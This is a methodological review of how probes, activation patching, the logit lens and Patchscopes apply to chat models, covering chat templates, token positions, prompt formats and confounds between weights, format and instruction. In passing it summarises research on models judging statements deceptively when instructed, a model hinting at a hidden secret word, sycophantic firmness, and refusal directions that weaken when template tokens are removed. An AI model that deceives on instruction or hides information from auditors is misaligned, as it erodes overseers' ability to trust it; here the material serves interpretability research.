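# Applying probes, activation patching, the logit lens and Patchscopes to instruction-tuned models: chat templates and prompt adaptation

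## What the methods read, and what a chat model is given

Probing, activation patching, the logit lens and Patchscopes are methods for examining the vectors that a language model computes between its input and output. Researchers developed them mostly on base models, which only continue text. Chat models are trained further to answer users in conversation, and the software around them wraps every message in special tokens before the model reads it. Anyone who applies one of these methods to a chat model has to decide how much of the wrapping to keep, which token to read and what to compare the result with, and each decision can change the result.

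### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, who built a tool for explaining such models to non-experts. The model turns each token into a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, and its value at one particular layer and position is an activation. (The word covers other internal vectors too, but here it usually means this one.)

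Through attention, each position can draw on information from earlier positions but not from later ones. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the model appends one token and runs again.

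The model predicts the next token after every token of the user's message, even in the middle of a sentence, but a chat window doesn't show these predictions. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, the students' confusion about this took up much of the session. The point matters here because an analyst can read any position, and each has its own prediction.

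### From base model to chat model

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages of post-training. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers (preference optimisation), and often undergoes some reinforcement learning. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, released the weights after each stage, so others can look for the stage at which a behaviour appeared.

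Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a library that runs open models, explains that chat-trained models continue a sequence of tokens, just as other language models do. A conversation therefore has to be converted into such a sequence, and the chat template is the fixed format for doing this. It adds template tokens around the messages to mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the same two purposes for the Gemma models' format, which Google applies both in training and in use.

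Each chat model has its own convention for which tokens mark the turns. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but mark the user's turn differently, and Google replaced Gemma's turn markers in version 4. Hugging Face warns that these models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### The four methods

An intermediate activation has the same length as the final one, so an analyst can send it through the output step early. This is the logit lens. For the residual stream $h$ at some layer and position it computes

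$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)),$$

where norm is the model's own final normalisation and $W_U$ its output matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary: the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show this from the additive structure of the model. If layer $\ell$ adds an update $F_\ell(h_\ell)$, the true final logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\big)$, and the logit lens sets the whole sum to zero.

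Zero is a convenient but sometimes bad choice. If the later layers add something that is far from zero on average, the lens leaves it out at every token, and its readings are biased towards some words whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, by comparing the lens's average prediction with the model's own. The gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models that differ about 75-fold in size were 0.0068 bits apart by the same measure. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. Later lenses try to correct for such problems. The tuned lens uses a learned map for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average linear effect of an activation on later outputs.

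A logit-lens reading can show that an activation already points towards certain output tokens, but it cannot show that later layers use this content. An activation may also carry information that matters later even though no related word ranks high. The lens works best when one predictable token comes next. Lincroft and colleagues note that a prompt that stops at the end of a sentence yields punctuation.

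A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The usual kind is linear and computes $P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$ for an activation $x$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. The analyst must choose the property and supply labelled examples in advance, a limitation the Bau Lab stresses in its interpretability teaching material. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that this does not prove the information affects what the model writes. For example, Laubrock found that probes recovered the truth or falsehood of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" almost perfectly in every model, although several base models did not use this information in their answers.

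Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The analyst runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on a second prompt that differs as little as possible. The analyst then repeats the second run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the output moves towards that of the first prompt, the information in the replacement activation was sufficient to move it. Lincroft and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which predicts "Rome" on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". They replaced the layer-20 activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the one at "Tower" from the matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the prediction became "Paris". The logit lens at the same "Tower" activation had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The patching result covers one site in one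 pair of prompts, and researchers usually test many layers, positions and pairs before they claim more.

A Patchscope inserts an activation from a source prompt into a different target prompt, which is worded to make the model describe the activation's content. The output is text, and it depends on the target prompt's wording as well as on the activation.

### One question, two prompts

As plain text, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" is a start-of-input marker followed by the words of the question, and its last token is the question mark. The table compares this with the chat template of Gemma 4, a current family of open-weight models. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains what the markers mean, and the line breaks are taken from prompts that the template produces.

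| Order | Token | Function | Also in the plain-text prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-input marker | opens the whole sequence | yes |
| 2 | turn-opening marker | begins a message | no |
| 3 | the word "user" | names the role | no |
| 4 | line break | separates the role from the message | no |
| 5 | What is the capital of France? (several tokens) | the user's question | yes; the prompt ends with its question mark |
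| 6 | turn-closing marker | ends the user's message | no |
| 7 | line break | separates the turns | no |
| 8 | turn-opening marker | begins the next message | no |
| 9 | the word "model" | names the role that writes next | no |
| 10 | line break | ends the header: **generation boundary** | no |

The generation boundary is the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. In the table it is a line break, which is correct for the small E2B and E4B versions of Gemma 4. In the 26B and 31B versions, Google's template adds four more tokens when thinking (the model's written reasoning before an answer) is off: a marker that opens a thinking channel, the word "thought", a line break and a marker that closes the channel. The boundary is then the closing marker. With thinking on, the boundary is the line break shown in the table, as a user's *Proposal* to repair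 the 31B template documents.

Templates for other model families end differently. For Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) takes the answer from a line break after an empty thinking block. A template can also add sentences the user didn't write. The example prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation opens with a system message containing a knowledge cut-off date, the current date and the line "You are a helpful assistant". Rendering errors and prefill (text the analyst places at the start of the reply) can also move the boundary.

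An analyst who reads "the last token" is reading a different kind of prediction in each version of the French question. In plain text, the last token is the question mark, where the model predicts whatever tends to follow such a question in written text. That may be the answer, a list of options or the next question of a quiz. In the template, the last token is the boundary, where the model predicts how a reply opens. If the reply is going to be "The capital of France is Paris", the right prediction at the boundary is "The", and "Paris" comes five words later. A logit lens that settles on "The" therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, because the answer isn't due yet at that position.

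The Colosseum prompt avoids the difficulty because it stops just before the name of the city. Lincroft and colleagues gave it to an instruction-tuned model, but as a bare sentence. In a user's turn, the same words are an odd, unfinished message, and the model might reply "Rome" or start the sentence again. Much of the older evidence on these methods comes from prompts like this, so adding the markers is not enough to move an experiment into a chat template.

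### Three causes of a difference

A method may give different readings for a base model on plain text and its instruction-tuned version in the chat template. Post-training has changed the weights, and the template has changed the format, meaning the tokens around the words. Often the instruction has changed too, because the base model received a sentence to complete and the chat model received a request. An analyst cannot tell from this comparison alone which of the three changes produced the difference.

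Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effects of weights and format on how models talk about themselves. Maczan tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters, giving them ten prompts that invite self-description, ten times each. Another language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or a claim to experience ("I feel").

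| Share of answers | Base model, plain text | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim to experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The new weights and the chat template shifted the rate of disclaimers in the same direction, but they had opposite effects on talk about feelings, shown in the second row. With the format held fixed, the new weights nearly tripled such talk, and the template then removed almost all of it. Comparing only the outer columns, 5.5% and 1%, would suggest that post-training makes models talk less about feelings, and would miss the increase from the weights.

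The activations shifted too. Maczan averaged them at a middle layer and found that the instruction-tuned models' averages on plain text were, on average, 38% of the way from the base model's to those of the same instruction-tuned model in its template. This figure is only suggestive, because the averages reflect everything that differs between the conditions, including the text each model generated.

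The relative effects of the weights and the chat template also vary by model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures, in logits, how firmly models keep to an answer. Llama-3.1 Instruct, Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 Instruct were about as firm on plain text as in their templates, differing by at most 1.4 logits, so their extra firmness over the base models comes from the weights. For Mistral's instruction-tuned models, the template raised firmness from roughly 5–8 logits to 14–16.

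Format can matter a great deal even when the weights and wording stay the same. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim under a different role label. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It flagged the error in 60% of arithmetic problems when a user message repeated the claim, and in 87% (26 of 30) when the claim was repeated in a block marked as memory. Part of that rise could come from seeing the claim twice. Comparing the outside labels with each other is cleaner because they all involve a second copy, and the rate was only 3% (1 of 30) when that copy was presented as a calculator's response.

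The instruction is the cause that analysts can most easily overlook, because changing it looks like rewording. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models the same factual statements and told them to judge each one truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 97% accurate under the truthful and neutral instructions and 10% accurate under the deceptive one. Its activations also changed, most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of 32 on statements about cities. Mistral-7B barely followed the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%, so the instruction's effect also depends on the model.

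A much smaller change of instruction also affects the activations. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a linear classifier that used chat models' activations to detect whether a question came with a 15-token request to think step by step, with accuracy rising to 100%. This is unsurprising, since prompts that differ by a constant sentence ought to produce different activations somewhere in the model. But it means that a probe trained on two classes of prompts with different instructions may have learned to detect the instructions.

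To isolate one cause, an analyst has to hold the other two fixed. Laubrock isolates the effect of weights by giving the base model and every post-trained checkpoint the same plain-text prompt, and marks any comparison across formats as confounded. The drawback is that the chat models then run outside the format in which people use them.

Results from the reverse arrangement, in which a base model is given a chat template, are harder to interpret. Maczan did not run it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish, so the comparison used plain text for the base model and the template for the chat model, which again mixes the two causes. The sycophancy experiments put every base model into its sibling's template and still obtained usable scores. The two results are compatible if the sycophancy experiments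 compared the logits of fixed answers, because that comparison returns a number even when the model can't write coherent text. That number may not mean the same thing as it does on plain text, so an analyst who relies on it should also look at what the base model writes.

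## Writing the input and checking it token by token

A controlled comparison requires the model to receive exactly the prompt the analyst intended. Formatting mistakes rarely cause an error message; the model still replies, and the probe or lens still returns numbers. The dependable way to catch them is to print the token ids (the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary) and read them one by one.

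### From a message list to token ids

The analyst first writes the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (usually system, user or assistant) and its content. Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` function converts the list into the model's native template. It can return a string or, with `tokenize=True`, token ids, which Hugging Face recommends as the safer option. The `add_generation_prompt` setting ends the prompt with the header that opens the assistant's turn. For a prefill, `continue_final_message` leaves the last message open so that the model continues it.

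The analyst next prints each token id with its position and text, keeping spaces and line breaks visible. The documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists functions for this in TransformerLens, a library for accessing a model's activations. They return the ids, the text of each token and the position of a given token. The analyst uses the printout to record where each segment starts and ends: any system message, the user's header, the user's words, the marker that closes the turn, the assistant's header, any thinking block and any prefill. The probe, lens or patch should use these recorded positions.

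Segments are easier to find if no token straddles the boundary between them. *Lend Me Your Eyes*, which studies how chat models read a text under different instructions, therefore tokenizes each prompt in five pieces: the template up to the text, the text, the instruction, a closing sentence and the end of the template. But tokenizing the pieces separately can produce different token ids from tokenizing the whole string. An analyst should compare the two lists of ids and, if they differ, use one method for every prompt.

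### One sentence in four formats

"The capital of France is" is a typical prompt from work on base models. The table shows four ways to give it to a chat model, using Qwen3's template with thinking off.

| Format | What the analyst writes | Last token | What should come next | Comparable with the base model on plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The capital of France is | "is" | "Paris", with a leading space | Yes, the input is identical |
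| Bare user turn | User: The capital of France is | line break after the empty thinking block | the first word of a reply, perhaps "The" or "Paris" | No |
| One-word question | User: What is the capital of France? Answer in one word. | the same line break | "Paris", without a leading space | Only loosely: the answer is the same, but the request and the answer's token id differ |
| Prefill | User: What is the capital of France? Start of reply: The capital of France is | "is" | "Paris", with a leading space | Closely: the last words and the answer's id match, but a question and markers precede them |

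Most tokenizers give a word one id when a space precedes it and another at the start of a line, a difference that is easy to miss. An analyst who tracks the id for " Paris", with the leading space it usually has in plain text, may find it ranked low at the generation boundary even though the model is about to write "Paris" without the space.

The bare user turn is the weakest choice because the model may complete the unfinished message or start it again, as with the Colosseum sentence. Asking for one word avoids this and puts the answer at the boundary, which is why *Lend Me Your Eyes* does so in every prompt. But a probe could detect this added instruction, so an experiment should include it in every prompt or in none.

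The prefill gives the closest match. Its printout should show a turn-opening marker, "user", a line break, the question, a turn-closing marker, a line break, another turn-opening marker, "assistant", a line break, the empty thinking block and then "The capital of France is", with nothing after "is". For a closer comparison, the analyst can give the base model the question and the unfinished sentence as plain text, separated by a line break so that "The" keeps the same token id. The two runs then differ only in the weights and the template tokens. Running the chat model on the same plain text separates the effects of the two.

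With a prefill, however, the analyst chooses how the reply begins, so the result shows what the model does after that opening but not whether it would have chosen that opening itself. Even one added token can change a model's accuracy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that appending the word "To" to mathematics prompts raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by 10 to 11 percentage points on six benchmarks. The baselines were about 25% with greedy decoding and about 14% with sampling.

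### Faults and how they show in the printout

A prompt can mistakenly begin with two beginning-of-sequence tokens. Many tokenizers add this token to any text they receive, and chat templates normally include it already, so rendering the chat as a string and then tokenizing it produces two unless `add_special_tokens=False` is set. TransformerLens can cause the same error because by default it adds the token to any string, even for models trained without one. When the token is doubled, the printout shows the same id at the first two positions. Every later token moves by one, so positions counted from the start are off by one, while positions counted from the end are still correct.

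Passing ids instead of a string avoids the problem. Removing the extra token afterwards is less reliable because, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, prepending it can change how some tokenizers, such as Llama's, split the text. Typing the token into the prompt by hand may also produce the wrong tokens, even when the string looks right. Mistral AI explains that its software adds the token as an id and that the tokenizer never receives the written form.

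Words before the user's turn that the analyst didn't write are usually a default system message, like the one in Llama 3.1's template. Keeping it is reasonable when studying how the model behaves in ordinary use, and *Lend Me Your Eyes* keeps it, but it should be the same in every condition. If the template fills in today's date, the token ids change from day to day, and activations stored last week come from a different prompt. The analyst should then set a constant date.

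Some templates move or delete messages. Mistral AI puts the system prompt at the start of the first user message by default, so a comparison of system and user instructions may only compare two positions in the same user turn. Gemma 3's template has no system or tool role. Chen and colleagues found that it turns a system message into a user turn and drops a tool message without raising an error.

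Ordinary characters can merge into one token where two segments meet. Many tokenizers fuse a full stop with the line breaks after it, so the "last token of the user's text" also contains part of the format. In the printout, this token has characters from both segments. A stray space after "The capital of France is" usually becomes its own token, so the model must then produce "Paris" without its leading space. Spacing also differs between versions of one developer's template. Mistral's first tokenizer puts a space between the user marker and the user's first word, but its later Tekken tokenizer doesn't.

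If the generation boundary is missing, the printout stops at the end of the user's turn, with no assistant header. Hugging Face warns that the model may then continue the user's message instead of answering it. Testing the prompt in Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline won't reveal the mistake, because the pipeline adds the header by default. Llama 3's template opens the reply with a header naming the assistant, so the remark in Hugging Face's guide that models like Llama need no such header is true of Llama 2 but not of Llama 3.

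An empty thinking block appears between the assistant's header and the boundary, as in the Qwen3 prompts above. With thinking on, the first tokens the model writes belong to its reasoning, so a reading taken there gives little information about the answer. Chen and colleagues left reasoning models out of an analysis of first tokens because Qwen3-30B reliably started with "Okay", whatever it went on to conclude. Prefilling text in the reply closes the reasoning before generation starts, while prefilling the separate reasoning field leaves it open. An analyst who wants the model to continue a line of reasoning therefore needs to use the reasoning field.

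The last fault is closing the assistant's turn when the analyst meant to prefill it. By default, the template treats the assistant's message as complete and adds a turn-closing marker. In the French example, the printout then ends with that marker instead of "is", and the model predicts what follows a finished reply. Setting `continue_final_message` removes the marker. Combining it with `add_generation_prompt` raises an error, but using `add_generation_prompt` alone opens a second assistant turn after the intended prefill without raising an error.

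### How much the role label matters

Every message needs a role, and Chen and colleagues used the planted errors described earlier to measure how much the choice of role matters. They used nine models and three tasks: school arithmetic, generated puzzles about the order of five items, and multiple-choice logic problems. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. They selected problems in which the model, when not asked to check its work, had continued for two turns without correcting the false claim, so the rates don't describe errors in general.

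In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, while the other conditions repeated it under an outside label. The memory block was a system message inside a tag named "memory". A checksum confirmed that the copied claim matched the original byte for byte. A fixed judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, classified whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong, and a second judge agreed with it on 92.5% of 200 replies.

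| Model and task | Flagged in baseline | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | +27* | +27* | +53* |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | +60* | +3 | +87* |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | +17 | +3 | +17 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | +50* | +47* | +43* |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | +40* | +37* | +40* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67% | +7 | 0 | +23* |
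| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30% | +67* | not applicable | +67* |
| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20% | +73* | +73* | +80* |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53% | −3 | 0 | +30* |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | +80* | +57* | +63* |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | +93* | +27* | +77* |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 67% | +7 | +17 | +13 |

The last three columns give changes from the baseline in percentage points, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. Ten of the twelve combinations show a significant increase under at least one label. The same label can affect models very differently. On the same task, the calculator's response added 73 points for Phi-4 and 3 for Llama. For Gemma, the user and memory conditions scored exactly the same because the template rendered both as user turns, and the calculator condition stayed at the baseline because the template left the calculator's message out of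 the prompt. An analyst who hadn't checked the rendered prompt could have wrongly concluded that Gemma ignores calculators.

The increases are in how often a model names the error, not in how often it solves the problem. In the arithmetic baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of cases and Llama in 70%, and no label changed these rates significantly.

Further tests on Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic problems help separate the effect of the role from the effects of repetition, brackets and tag wording. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate only from 17% to 23%, so repetition explains little of the 70% in the memory condition. However, putting the copied claim in brackets with no role label gave 33%, and a neutral tag gave 40%. A system message with a nonsense word as its tag gave 30%, no better than the brackets, while the tag "retrieved"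 gave 63%. Much of the memory effect on this model therefore seems to come from the word in the tag and not from the system role, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the role label is the main cause. The user message, which adds no such word, gave 43%, barely above the neutral tag's 40%.

The label also changed the prediction at the boundary. For Qwen2.5-72B, agreement words such as "Indeed" had a combined probability of 0.001 in the baseline and 0.226 in the memory condition. Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma didn't show this pattern. An analyst who compares readings from messages with different roles should expect the label and its wording to cause some difference, and needs a control with the same content in the same role.

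### Formats for a base model

A base model has no native chat template, so the analyst must choose a format for it. Using the template of its instruction-tuned version makes the two prompts identical, but the base model may never have learned what the markers mean. Sinii and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B has no pretrained special tokens for chat, so they gave it plain-text role names instead, but they used special tokens with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Printing the tokens doesn't show whether a marker was trained, because an untrained marker also has a valid id.

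If a marker is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens, which you can see in a token-by-token check. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies a template from another tokenizer and updates both the base model and its tokenizer. Any marker this function adds has no learned meaning until someone trains the model on it.

*Lend Me Your Eyes* gave four base models the chat templates of their instruction-tuned siblings and measured how attention from the last prompt position to a text changed with the question. It changed far less than in the instruction-tuned models. Unfamiliar template markers might contribute to this, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the one clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B, on news articles.

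Written role names, such as "User:" and "Assistant:", need no special tokens, so they can be used with any base model. Mistral AI cautions that this format has problems. One obvious problem is that "Assistant:" inside a message looks like the start of a new turn. The format also differs from the one the chat model was trained on. Sinii and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the six mathematics benchmarks in both formats. It averaged 3.3% with written role names and 11.8% with special tokens, although the instructions in the two prompts also differed.

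The same experiments show that the prompt format can affect whether an intervention appears to work. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream, to improve the base model's mathematics under written role names. When they added these vectors to the instruction-tuned model, its score rose from 3.3% to 17.0% with written role names but stayed at 11.7% with special tokens. Testing only one format would have been misleading about whether the vectors transfer between the two models.

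Another option is to put a few complete example exchanges before the real question. A base model can then answer in the same style, for instance with one word. But the examples also supply content and suggest which answers are likely, so the chat model needs the same examples, and their effect on the base model has to be measured separately.

Plain text is the best default for comparing weights because it is the only one of these formats that a base model was certainly trained on. It suits tasks that can be written as text to continue, such as "The capital of France is". Refusing a request, following a system message and correcting an earlier turn have no natural plain-text version, so studying them requires one of the dialogue formats.

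## Choosing which tokens to read

The model produces one activation per prompt token at every layer, and most analyses read only one or a few of them. Two tokens a few positions apart can give different results, even when both come after the whole question.

### What each position has seen

The table follows "What is the capital of France?" through Gemma's template, assuming that the model will reply "The capital of France is Paris".

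| Position | Token in the example | What it has seen | What should come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last content word | "France" | the question without its question mark | the question mark |
| End of the user's text | "?" | the whole question | turn-closing marker |
| First template token after the text | turn-closing marker | the question, and that it is over | line break |
| Second | line break | the same | turn-opening marker |
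| Third | turn-opening marker | the same, and that a new turn begins | "model" |
| Fourth | "model" | the same, and who writes next | line break |
| Generation boundary | line break | the whole prompt | "The" |
| First reply tokens | "The", "capital" | the prompt and the reply so far | the next word of the reply |
| Average over a span | every token in the span | a mixture, because early tokens have seen less | no single token |

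"The end of the user's turn" can mean either the question mark or the turn-closing marker, so an analyst should say which. The last content word is a good place to look for facts about that word, as in the Colosseum experiment. But if the user then writes "and answer in German", the activation at "France" contains nothing about German.

The template fixes the next token at positions between the turns, so the model can predict it almost without using the question. The activations at these positions may still hold information about the question, because later positions can attend to them.

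The first reply tokens themselves differ between prompts. If one reply begins with "Sorry" and another with "Sure", a probe can separate refusals from answers by detecting the word. Prefilling both replies with the same opening removes this difference, but the analyst then chooses the opening instead of letting the model generate it.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the generation boundary in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. At each layer and position they computed two average activations: $\mu_{RH}$ for harmful requests that the model refused and $\mu_{AH}$ for harmless requests that it answered. They scored any other activation $h$ by

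$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH}),$$

which is positive when $h$ is more similar to the refused harmful requests. They then applied the score to requests for which harmfulness and refusal come apart, namely harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

In Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were more similar to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones. At the generation boundary, they were more similar to the answered harmless requests. This reversal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

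If a probe is trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the labels can't show whether it has learned harmfulness or refusal. The choice of token may decide which it learns. Part of the grouping at the boundary may reflect the next word, since the model is about to write "Sorry" or "Here".

A steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the distinction. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction from the end of the request pushed the model towards "Certainly", but the model still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction from the boundary.

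The same models refused less often when Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens after the request. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Without the assistant's header, however, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The refusal rate counted stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a continuation would have counted as acceptance. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the decision to refuse is made at those tokens.

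*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports a large drop in refusals after this deletion and attributes it to the unfamiliar input. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In both models studied, the features linked to refusal were strongest on the closing template tokens, and their activation fell sharply when those tokens were missing. Deleting the template therefore changes the reading, but it is a poor control because it also gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on.

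### What chat tuning adds at template tokens

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) searched for features that exist in a chat model but not in its base model. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models and uses the same few features to describe both models' activations on a given text. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and it counts as chat-only if its direction in the base model has a norm near zero.

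One study trained crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The usual training method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but about two thirds of these were also present in the base model. A different sparsity rule gave 134 chat-only features, only one of which was also present in the base model. Of the 134, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on those tokens.

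The percentages describe about 50 and 90 features at one layer of one small model, and the features vary a lot. One that responds to requests for detailed information had 93% of its activations on template tokens, while one that detects false statements by the user had 16%. A second false-statement detector had 48%, so the same kind of information can appear on both the user's words and the template.

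Minder and colleagues then tested how much the activations on template tokens contribute to the chat model's predictions:

1. They collected 512 user requests with replies by the chat model, and computed the layer-13 activations of both models on each conversation.
2. They built a mixed set, with the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else.
3. They passed the mixture through the chat model's remaining layers and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

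The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they move apart.

| Comparison with the chat model | Full response | First nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat activations at template tokens only | 0.239 | 0.507 |

Template tokens alone closed about half the gap over the full response and 70% of it over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2 to 10). Including the first token would have inflated the result, because the model predicts it at the generation boundary, a template token that keeps its original activation.

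The baseline also shows that a comparison of base and chat models is most sensitive in the opening tokens of the reply, where their predictions differ more than three times as much as over the whole reply. Later on, both models have many of the chat model's words in their context, which probably makes its style easier to continue.

The inserted activations came from a chat model after 13 layers of processing the user's request. They could carry a summary of the request, a general signal that an assistant is about to answer, or both. The result shows that these positions matter, but not which information the activations carry.

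### One token, several tokens or an average

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. They compared giving the models every activation in a prompt, which might avoid the need to choose a position, with giving them a single activation from a token they judged likely to hold the information.

| Task | What the reader must find | Single token tested | Better input |
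|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | a secret word that the model hints at but never says | marker opening the assistant's turn | single token |
| User gender | the gender that the model assumes | marker opening the assistant's turn | full sequence |
| Secret side constraint | an encoded instruction in the prompt | last token of the tag for the instruction | full sequence |
| PersonaQA | facts about an invented person | last token of the person's name | full sequence |

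On Taboo, a version of the reader trained only on questions about system prompts improved from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received the single marker. This marker is the third of Gemma's five closing tokens, two places before the generation boundary. The Taboo prompt only demands the word, so most of its tokens may add little. The side constraint is spread over many prompt tokens, which would explain why one token was not enough.

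For user gender, reading only the last ten tokens scored slightly higher than reading the full sequence (0.995 versus 0.970). Five of the ten are template tokens, and the rest come from the user's question. The gain is small, and both scores are close to the maximum. This task had known answers, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a real audit may have none to guide the choice of position, and they recommend the full sequence as the default.

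In ordinary classification, a reader given every activation by default may reconstruct the prompt's text and answer from that, so good performance doesn't show that the model had computed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained mostly on single tokens in their classification tasks. They drew each token at random from the last few positions, because a reader always given the same position generalised poorly.

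Averaging, by contrast, merges all the activations into one vector before anything reads them. It suits a property that lasts through a reply. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, averaged over reply tokens to measure how far a model had moved from its usual assistant manner towards a role it was playing. But a signal on only one token nearly vanishes in an average over a hundred. In short prompts, the average also comes largely from template tokens. The French question has about seven tokens, and Gemma's template adds eight.

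### The five tokens between the turns

Danilov and colleagues studied the tokens between the turns in more detail. They ran Gemma-3-4B-IT on 42,500 prompts that had it answer as the normal assistant, play one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) or write a story. They used sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34 to look for features at each of the five closing template tokens, at "you" in the prompt and at "I" in the reply.

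The researchers kept a feature at a template token only if it was active in at least 40% of samples. They also removed features that were about equally frequent in all settings, and template-token features that disappeared when the wording changed, for example from "You are" to "Respond as". These filters and a final test of each feature's effect on the output left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, out of many thousands.

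The last line break, which is the generation boundary, gained the most features in deeper layers. It held 18 of the remaining features (17%) at layer 9, 83 (37%) at layer 17 and 90 (46%) at layer 22. The paper attributes the increase to features for tone, such as "childlike" or "formal", and for subject matter, such as teaching or machinery. The model needs this information when it starts a reply. Each feature is counted only at the position where it was strongest on average, so a feature counted at the boundary may also be active at the other four tokens.

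Two features at layer 9, both associated with speaking as a character instead of as the assistant, show how much an analysis can miss because of the token positions it reads.

| | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Main position | second line break between the turns | stretches of character speech |
| Share of tokens where active | 1–3% | 21–43% |
| Normal assistant samples with any activity | 7.7% | 4.3% |
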